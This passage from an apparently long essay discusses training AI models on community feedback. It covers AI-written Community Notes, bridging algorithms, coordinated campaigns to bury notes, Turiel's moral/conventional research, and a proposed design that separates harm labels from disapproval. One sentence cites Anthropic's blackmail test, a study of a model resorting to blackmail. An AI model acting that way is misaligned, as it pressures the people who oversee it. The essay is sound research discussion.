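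Raters could also tag their reasons. They praised the AI's sources more often than human writers' sources, and called its notes argumentative or biased less often. Its sources also scored higher for factual reporting in an independent rating of news outlets. But raters who had reservations about a note tagged it as incorrect about equally often whether an AI (24.0%) or a person (22.6%) had written it. So the tags show an advantage for the AI in tone and sourcing, but not in perceived accuracy. Raters also tagged the AI's notes as unnecessary more often, frequently because it had corrected a joke or an opinion.

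R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) reports that X displayed 18.0% of AI-written notes over the seven months to March 2026, more than double the rate for human notes. This seems to contradict the lower display rate for AI notes, but the comparison covers all notes. AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, whereas people can write about any post, so the difference may come from the posts rather than the writing.

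In February 2026, X introduced Collaborative Notes, which Grok drafts and then revises using raters' written suggestions. Keith Coleman of X calls this "continuous learning from community feedback" in Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026). *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) analysed 19,146 versions of these notes and found that suggestions improved them, especially suggestions that challenged the previous draft's main claim. Grok was most likely to adopt factual corrections and additional context, and rarely adopted subjective judgements about policy.

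X nevertheless displayed collaborative notes less often than notes written by humans alone or by AI alone. De and colleagues identify a shortage of ratings as a major bottleneck. The collaborative notes also tended to cover posts that attracted no other notes, which may have been harder cases.

### Accuracy, delay and notes that never appear

Miller and colleagues review three studies of whether the system works. Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate. Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that users would delete them.

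All three studies first appeared before AI writers joined, so they cannot show whether a model trained to win approval would be as accurate. There are also plenty of authoritative sources on vaccines. And even if most displayed notes are accurate, the system may have hidden many other accurate ones.

A note cannot undo the sharing that happened before it appeared. X's smallest feed for AI writers contains the posts with the most requests for a note, and in June 2026 the median post there was ten hours old. In the largest feed, where a single sign of doubt from a user is enough to include a post, the median was about three hours. Training a model to write faster would not remove the wait for requests or for ratings.

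Only 10.9% of proposed notes are visible on X, according to Social Media Lab's *About the NoteTracker Dashboard*. Miller and colleagues found that 54% of undecided notes had fewer than ten ratings, so the other 46% had enough ratings but not enough agreement. On Instagram, notes covered 3% of the false posts that one fact-checking website had debunked, as Mantzarlis (2026) reports in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*. A training procedure that treated every hidden note as bad would fail to distinguish notes that are wrong from notes that few people rated or that raters honestly disagreed about.

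This matters most in partisan disputes. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a claim that officials had rigged the count in the Los Angeles mayoral election, based on screenshots of changing totals on the Associated Press website. California's governor, the Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claim. Both people and AI writers submitted notes, but none passed the rating process. DiResta still supports the idea of Community Notes, because people who distrust institutions may accept a correction from other users. Notes get this credibility from requiring agreement between people who usually disagree, but that requirement also lets one side block a note.

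### Coordinated ratings

Bridging makes it hard for one faction to get its own note displayed, but does much less to stop it from hiding someone else's. In the invented example, note B has a score of 0.50. If approval on one side falls from 70% to 40%, the score drops to 0.35 and the note disappears. That would take 24 people changing their ratings on the larger side but only six on the smaller side, in which case the note would still have 64 helpful ratings out of 100.

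Columbia Journalism Review describes an attempt to organize ratings of a note. The note, which refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy, was rated helpful within about three hours. The account that made the claim then asked the more than 160,000 subscribers of its Telegram channel to rate the note as not helpful, and about a day later the note lost its helpful status. The timing doesn't prove that the subscribers caused the change. Researchers at the Tow Center found at least twenty other instances of this channel and another one urging subscribers to rate notes.

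X and Meta have some defences. Li, De and colleagues mention checks on who can become a rater, limits on the influence of any one account, and detection of coordinated groups. These defences matter more if a model trains on the ratings, because a successful campaign could then affect future notes as well as the one it targeted.

### One-sided and shared disapproval

A designer applying bridging to sanctions has to decide whether to look for agreed approval or agreed disapproval. Note A has neither. X has a separate rule for agreed disapproval, which marks a note as not helpful if at least three raters on each side have judged it, the average rating is 0.4 or lower on both sides, and the mean of those two averages is 0.3 or lower.

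The table applies this rule to five invented acts, again with 80 people on one side and 20 on the other. Anyone who doesn't object approves.

| Act | Objections from the 80 | Objections from the 20 | Total objections | Agreed disapproval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, and both sides object | 80% | 80% | 80 | Yes |
| Harmless, but it offends the larger side | 80% | 5% | 65 | No |
| Harmful, but only the smaller side objects | 5% | 80% | 20 | No |
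| A harmful habit that both sides share | 5% | 5% | 5 | No |
| A harmless oddity that both sides dislike | 80% | 80% | 80 | Yes |

A simple majority vote would wrongly condemn the harmless act in the second row, and bridging prevents this. But bridging doesn't take into account whether the act was harmful. If the act had hurt someone and the smaller side was protecting one of its own members, the ratings could be identical, and bridging would discard a sound complaint.

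The third row shows the sound minority view. A majority vote would ignore it too, but a reward signal that subtracted a point per objection would at least penalize this act more than the shared habit, by 20 points instead of 5. The rule for agreed disapproval penalizes neither act.

Using the quality term as a continuous reward, as in the 2025 proposal, would preserve some of both the minority's objection and the faction's. Averaging the two sides' approval rates gives 57.5% for each of the acts in the second and third rows and 95% for the harmful habit. This reward would still train a model to choose the harmful habit over a harmless act that offends one side.

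Bridging changes nothing in the last two rows, because there is no disagreement for it to use. Likewise, when every member enforces a wasteful norm, as in the destructive game, a model would learn the same lesson from raw and bridged votes. The bridged votes might look more trustworthy, though, because people with opposing politics had agreed.

The method also depends on which disagreement it detects. On X, the main division between raters is political. People who resent being shown up by a generous member may be equally common on the left and the right, in which case their sanctions would look like agreement across the divide.

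A designer could define the sides differently for a particular group. In a public goods game, for instance, a sanction might count only if both high and low contributors supported it. This would stop free riders from punishing cooperators out of revenge, but it might also let them veto fines on free riding. They would not always use that veto, since Andrews found that free riders in most of the sixteen cities punished each other more than they punished cooperators.

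## Judging harm separately from disapproval

When everybody shares a harmful habit, neither bridging nor a limit on whom a group may punish can produce a penalty for it. The penalty has to come from a separate judgement of harm. Since the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and his colleagues have looked for such a judgement by asking children whether an act would still be wrong if there were no rule against it.

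### Turiel's question

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction* describes a test in which a child hears a short story, perhaps about a pupil who pushes another off a swing or one who comes to school in pyjamas. If the child says the act is wrong, the interviewer asks why. The interviewer also asks whether it would still be wrong if the principal said there was no rule against it, or if it happened at another school or in another country. Turiel calls the child's judgement moral if the child says yes each time, and conventional if the child says no.

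By their fourth birthday, most children in the early studies said that pushing was wrong even if the principal allowed it, usually because it hurt somebody, but that wearing pyjamas was acceptable with permission. *How Do Children Socially Learn from Narrative Fiction* counts more than 100 studies that found an emerging capacity for moral judgement in preschoolers. Turiel's moral category is wider than everyday harm because it includes injustice and violated rights as well as injury. His conventional breaches are close to harmless deviance, because they break a rule people expect others to follow but hurt nobody.

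Nucci and Turiel (1976), in *Social Interactions and the Development of Social Concepts in Pre-School Children*, recorded how people reacted when children at four preschools misbehaved. They classed 48 incidents as moral and 50 as conventional. Adults reacted about as intensely to both kinds (average ratings of 1.42 and 1.45), so a learner that noticed only how strongly adults disapproved could not have told which acts hurt someone.

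The other children's reactions were more informative. A child responded to 82.5% of the moral incidents, and that child was almost always the victim, who often cried or gave angry orders. Children responded to only four of the conventional incidents, and in three of those they were copying an adult. These were preliminary figures without statistical tests, but they suggest that a record of who objected and what they said can reveal harm that the strength of the objection does not.

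Children may not distinguish moral from conventional rules as early as the classic studies suggest. In *No Fair!*, most four-year-olds said an act would still be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whether it broke a moral rule (70%) or a conventional one (64%). The difference between those figures could easily be due to chance.

### Harmless acts that people condemn

If Turiel is right, people who think an act hurts nobody should treat it as a matter of convention or personal choice. Haidt, Koller and Dias tested this in *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?* (1993) with 180 adults and 180 children from richer and poorer groups in Philadelphia and the Brazilian cities of Recife and Porto Alegre. The participants heard stories about offensive acts done in private. In one, a woman cuts up her old national flag and cleans the bathroom with it. In another, a family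 eats its dog after a car kills it.

The interviewers asked separately whether the act hurt anyone, whether seeing it would bother the participant, whether somebody should stop or punish the person, and whether it would be fine for one country to have such a custom and another not to. The table covers only cases in which an adult said the act hurt nobody but would be upsetting to see.

| Adults | Somebody should stop or punish the person | The custom is wrong in any country |
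|---|---|---|
| Recife, poorer | 65% | 76% |
| Recife, students | 47% | 33% |
| Porto Alegre, poorer | 60% | 79% |
| Porto Alegre, students | 41% | 28% |
| Philadelphia, poorer | 78% | 60% |
| Philadelphia, students | 16% | 10% |

In all three cities, poorer adults mostly condemned acts that they had just called harmless. Students condemned them less often, especially in Philadelphia.

Haidt and colleagues also checked whether participants' answers about harm or about being bothered better matched their views on whether the custom was wrong everywhere. In the four most permissive groups (the students in each city and the richer Philadelphia children), answers about harm matched in 66% of cases and answers about being bothered in 55%. In the seven groups that condemned the acts most, the figures were 56% and 70%. A reward model trained on those seven groups' disapproval would learn more about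 what upsets people than about what hurts them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out two weaknesses in this study. Turiel's school does not treat a wish to punish as a sign of moral judgement, because people punish breaches of convention too. Haidt and colleagues also never asked whether an authority could permit the acts. But two later studies by Berniūnas and colleagues asked questions much closer to Turiel's and still found that people gave moral responses to many acts they considered harmless.

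Sometimes people see harm that researchers have overlooked. In an experiment by the philosopher Shaun Nichols, participants said it was wrong for a dinner guest to spit in his own water glass even if the hosts allowed it, and Nichols attributed this to disgust. Royzman and colleagues repeated the experiment and asked whether the spitting affected anyone negatively. Seventy-one percent of their participants said it did, and this group was more likely than the rest to say that the hosts' permission made no difference.

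People can also condemn an act first and look for harm afterwards. One child in Haidt and colleagues' study disapproved of the woman with the flag and then explained, hesitantly, that the flag might clog the drain. A designer who asks the same people about harm and disapproval may therefore get two answers that both come from their initial disapproval.

### Harmful acts that people excuse

Turiel's theory also implies that permission should not make a harmful act acceptable. *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (Kelly, Stich and colleagues, 2007) tested this in an online survey of 1,635 adults. Each participant read two versions of one scenario. In one scenario, a sergeant threatens and physically abuses trainee commandos during mock interrogations, with his superiors' approval in one version and against their orders in the other.

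| Act | Acceptable if authorities do not forbid it | Acceptable if they forbid it |
|---|---|---|
| Abusing military trainees | 58% | 9% |
| Hitting | 52% | 14% |
| Spanking a disruptive pupil | 44% | 5% |
| Whipping | 22% | 6% |
| Abusing prisoners | 15% | 1% |
| Pulling hair | 14% | 4% |

People found every act more acceptable when authorities allowed it. This included hitting and hair-pulling, which resemble the playground examples in Turiel's studies. In four of the six cases, however, most people still objected to the permitted act. The order of the two versions also affected answers in most of the study's scenarios, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unclear how to interpret this.

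People can accept an act and still think it harmful. Someone may think a mock interrogation injures trainees but prepares them for capture, and may take the army's approval as a sign that somebody has weighed the injury against the benefit. Turiel's question measures whether an act's wrongness depends on a rule, which is related to whether the act does harm but is not the same. Haidt and colleagues asked a question closer to what a designer needs: "Is anyone hurt by what [the actor] did? Who? How?"

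### How language models judge these acts

Delphi, an early model for predicting moral judgements, called all five of Haidt and colleagues' stories morally wrong, according to *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022). *Would ChatGPT Let Me Eat My Dead Dog?* tested GPT-4o, o1-preview and GPT-5 on similar harmless taboos. The models were slightly more lenient than people, but their ratings of how wrong an act was followed their ratings of how much it would bother someone, not of how much harm it did. In this respect they resembled the seven groups that condemned the acts most.

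GPT-5 condemned these acts but often helped with them when asked. The paper treats this as a failure to act on moral judgement. Judged by harm, though, helping may be reasonable and the condemnation may be the mistake. GPT-5 always refused in a comparison scenario where the user stated a malicious intention, so it did treat that case differently from these acts.

In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) examined the internals of 14 open-weight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They used 227 pairs of short phrases with one small difference, such as comforting versus mocking a crying child. Some pairs differed morally, and others differed in prudence, manners, taste or the quality of evidence. A third set only described better or worse things and situations.

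The researchers copied the output of individual attention heads, which carry information between words, from one phrase in a pair to the other to see which heads changed the verdict. The heads that changed moral verdicts had a similar effect on verdicts about the other norms. Their share of the total effect on moral pairs, divided by their share on the other norms, was 1.00 when the prompt included the word "morally" and 0.90 when it did not.

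Yet when asked what kind of matter a phrase concerned, every model favoured the human annotators' category 81% to 92% of the time. Liga and colleagues also removed the internal signal for the moral category, or swapped it for another, in eight models. In seven of them, this weakened moral verdicts by only 2% to 11%. These models can tell a moral matter from a breach of manners but make little use of the difference when they judge. A designer would therefore do better to ask a model what kind of norm is involved than to infer it from the verdict. The moral pairs included dishonesty and disloyalty, so the study does not isolate harm. Much larger models may also work differently.

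*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) gives another reason to ask the questions separately. Steering models towards disgust made them condemn acts more, although their condemnation still largely rose and fell with perceived harm.

Models are also uneven at predicting disapproval. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025), they predicted those norms more accurately than nearly all individual people. But *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026), which compared six models with 871 people who judged 450 breaches of norms, found that the models overpredicted punishment. People expected family and close friends to do nothing in 22% of cases and strangers to do nothing in 60%, but the models too often predicted gossip or confrontation where people expected inaction. A model may therefore predict what a group considers inappropriate without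 predicting when its members would do nothing about it, and a designer would still need the group's own reactions to predict its sanctions.

### Two predictors and a review

A designer could build this distinction into training by collecting two labels for each act. One group of raters records whom the act hurts and how, or that it hurts nobody. A second group, drawn from the community, records only whether they disapprove. Using different people makes it less likely that disapproval will lead a rater to invent a victim.

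The designer then trains two predictors. *H* estimates the probability that a harm rater will name a victim, and *D* estimates the probability that a community member will disapprove. When they differ by more than a set amount, here 0.5, a human reviews the act.

The table applies this, with invented numbers, to the home-repair forum and its newcomer with the nail varnish.

| Reply | *H* | *D* | *H* − *D* | What happens |
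|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch the power off | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0 | No review |
| Insult the person who asked | 0.80 | 0.85 | −0.05 | Penalty without review |
| Switch it off and use nail varnish | 0.05 | 0.70 | −0.65 | Review |
| Leave the power on | 0.85 | 0.10 | +0.75 | Review |

Using nail varnish is harmless and rare. The reviewer first checks whether the harm raters missed something, such as damage to the insulation. If they didn't, the reviewer records the disapproval as a matter of custom and removes the penalty. The model can still learn that most people use coloured tape, but not that varnish is wrong.

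Leaving the power on during a repair is harmful and common. The harm raters have named the person doing the repair as the victim and an electric shock as the cause, so the reviewer can check their answer against safety guidance. Once the reviewer confirms it, the model receives a penalty that hardly anyone on the forum would have imposed.

A weighted average of the two predictors would be less reliable. If *D* has weight *w* and *H* has weight 1 − *w*, the penalty is 0.05 + 0.65*w* for the nail varnish and 0.85 − 0.75*w* for leaving the power on. When *w* exceeds 57%, the dangerous advice gets the lower penalty.

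Harm labels also work at a higher error rate than the filter on sanctions, which failed at 5.9% in the thousand-act example. If the reward is −1 for every act labeled harmful, and a share *e* of labels is wrong, a harmless oddity gets −*e* on average and a harmful habit gets −(1 − *e*). The harmless act gets the higher reward as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong.

In the same example, perfect harm labels would send 110 of the 1,000 acts to review, exactly the ones that the rarity model got wrong. If 5% of the harm labels were wrong, reviewers would see about 149 acts, and five or six of the 110 would go unreviewed. These figures assume that the labeling errors are independent. If everyone who labels harm shares the forum's belief that working on live wires is safe, *H* and *D* will both be low and nobody will review the advice. Electricians would be better raters for that question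 than forum members.

The harm predictor also has to score ordinary conversations, unlike Meta's separate safety reward, which scored only prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies. A high harm score cannot settle a case by itself. Haidt and colleagues mention dentistry and justified punishment as acts that hurt people but that many consider right. Community members would approve of the dentist, so the case would go to review. The reviewer would then need a basis for accepting this pain but not the forum's electric shocks.

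### Written principles

Developers already write standards that could help with such decisions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models gives reasons for much of what it asks. It tells Claude to consider how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it would affect and whether they have consented. Consent distinguishes the dentist from an attacker, but a count of objections does not record it. The constitution also includes a short list of absolute prohibitions, but it relies mostly on Claude's judgement.

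OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, ranks the instructions its models receive. OpenAI's own rules come first, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then those from users. Developers and users can change many default behaviours, such as tone, but they cannot override some rules. This resembles Turiel's question, with a developer in the principal's place, though a company can also make a rule permanent for legal reasons.

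Principles can cover acts that no community has yet encountered, and outsiders can read and criticise them. But someone still has to apply them to particular cases. A model can also state a principle without following it, so a developer would have to test its behaviour as well as its stated principles.

The evidence that giving models reasons helps them generalise is promising but indirect. Anthropic's blackmail test supports explaining a standard to a model, but it does not show how well explanations would work compared with a large record of sanctions, or which would have more influence on a model trained on both.

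### Whose idea of harm?

A more basic objection is that there may be no neutral standard of harm to write down. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo et al., 2024) treats appropriate conduct as determined by a community's practice and varying with the setting. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place in customer service. The paper credits Gillian Hadfield, who also worked on the case for silly rules, with a critical part in most of its ideas.

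On this view, learning what a community sanctions is a large part of learning how to behave there. Separate harm labels would add to the training signal the norms of whoever wrote the questions and chose the raters. Calling those norms "harm" would make them look more neutral than they are.

Research on the distinction between moral and conventional rules gives this objection some support. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and his colleagues asked people in India and the United States about a son who eats chicken the day after his father's death. Americans saw nothing wrong with it, but many Indian participants considered it a serious moral offence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turiel and his colleagues replied that the Indian participants were judging harm too, because they believed the son's meal would keep his father's soul from salvation.

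That reply preserves the link between morality and harm, but it makes harm labels harder to use. A rater who held this belief could sincerely name the father when asked whom the act hurt, and could describe the injury. Many American opponents of abortion likewise name the unborn child as the victim. A developer takes a position on a religious or philosophical question whether they keep or discard such answers.

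The choice of raters matters for the same reason. In Philadelphia, Haidt and colleagues interviewed students on the University of Pennsylvania campus and poorer adults outside a nearby McDonald's. A company that recruited raters only on campus would get a much narrower idea of wrongdoing than one that recruited in both places. Royzman, Landy and Goodwin suggest that such class differences may reflect reasoning rather than values. In their experiment, people who did worse on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture that had agreed to allow it. But the experiment did not compare richer and poorer people, so it is weak grounds for dismissing anyone's answers.

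The same findings leave it unclear which community should set a standard based on community practice. Students in Recife answered more like students in Philadelphia than like poorer adults in their own city. A model that followed "Recife's norms" would have to adopt one group's views or average the two into a position that few people held.

Communities may also recognise that some of their rules are only customs. Among Recife's poorer adults, 83% said that pushing a child off a swing was wrong in any country, compared with 40% for breaking a school's uniform rule and 37% for eating with one's hands. A separate question about harm would have been at least partly familiar to these adults. The evidence is weaker for Recife's poorer children, since large majorities said each of the three acts was wrong in any country (100%, 87% and 80%).

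People who disagree about almost everything else can also check whether many kinds of harm have occurred. Electric shocks injure people whatever their forum believes, and players in Abbink and colleagues' destructive game lost money by following their group's norm. A developer could limit automatic harm penalties to such injuries and losses, and send claims about souls, flags and offence to reviewers from the communities concerned. The disapproval predictor could still teach the model local manners.

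Someone who shares Leibo and colleagues' view could answer that giving priority to checkable injuries is itself a norm that suits some societies better than others. That is true, but a developer who relied only on a community's practice would have no grounds for correcting the repair forum. People can still disagree about how far a developer may go beyond such clear cases, particularly when nearly everyone in a community accepts an act that outsiders call harmful. Psychologists have not settled this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that "the jury is still out" on whether Turiel's definition of morality holds across cultures, and even if it does, that would not establish who has the authority to apply it.
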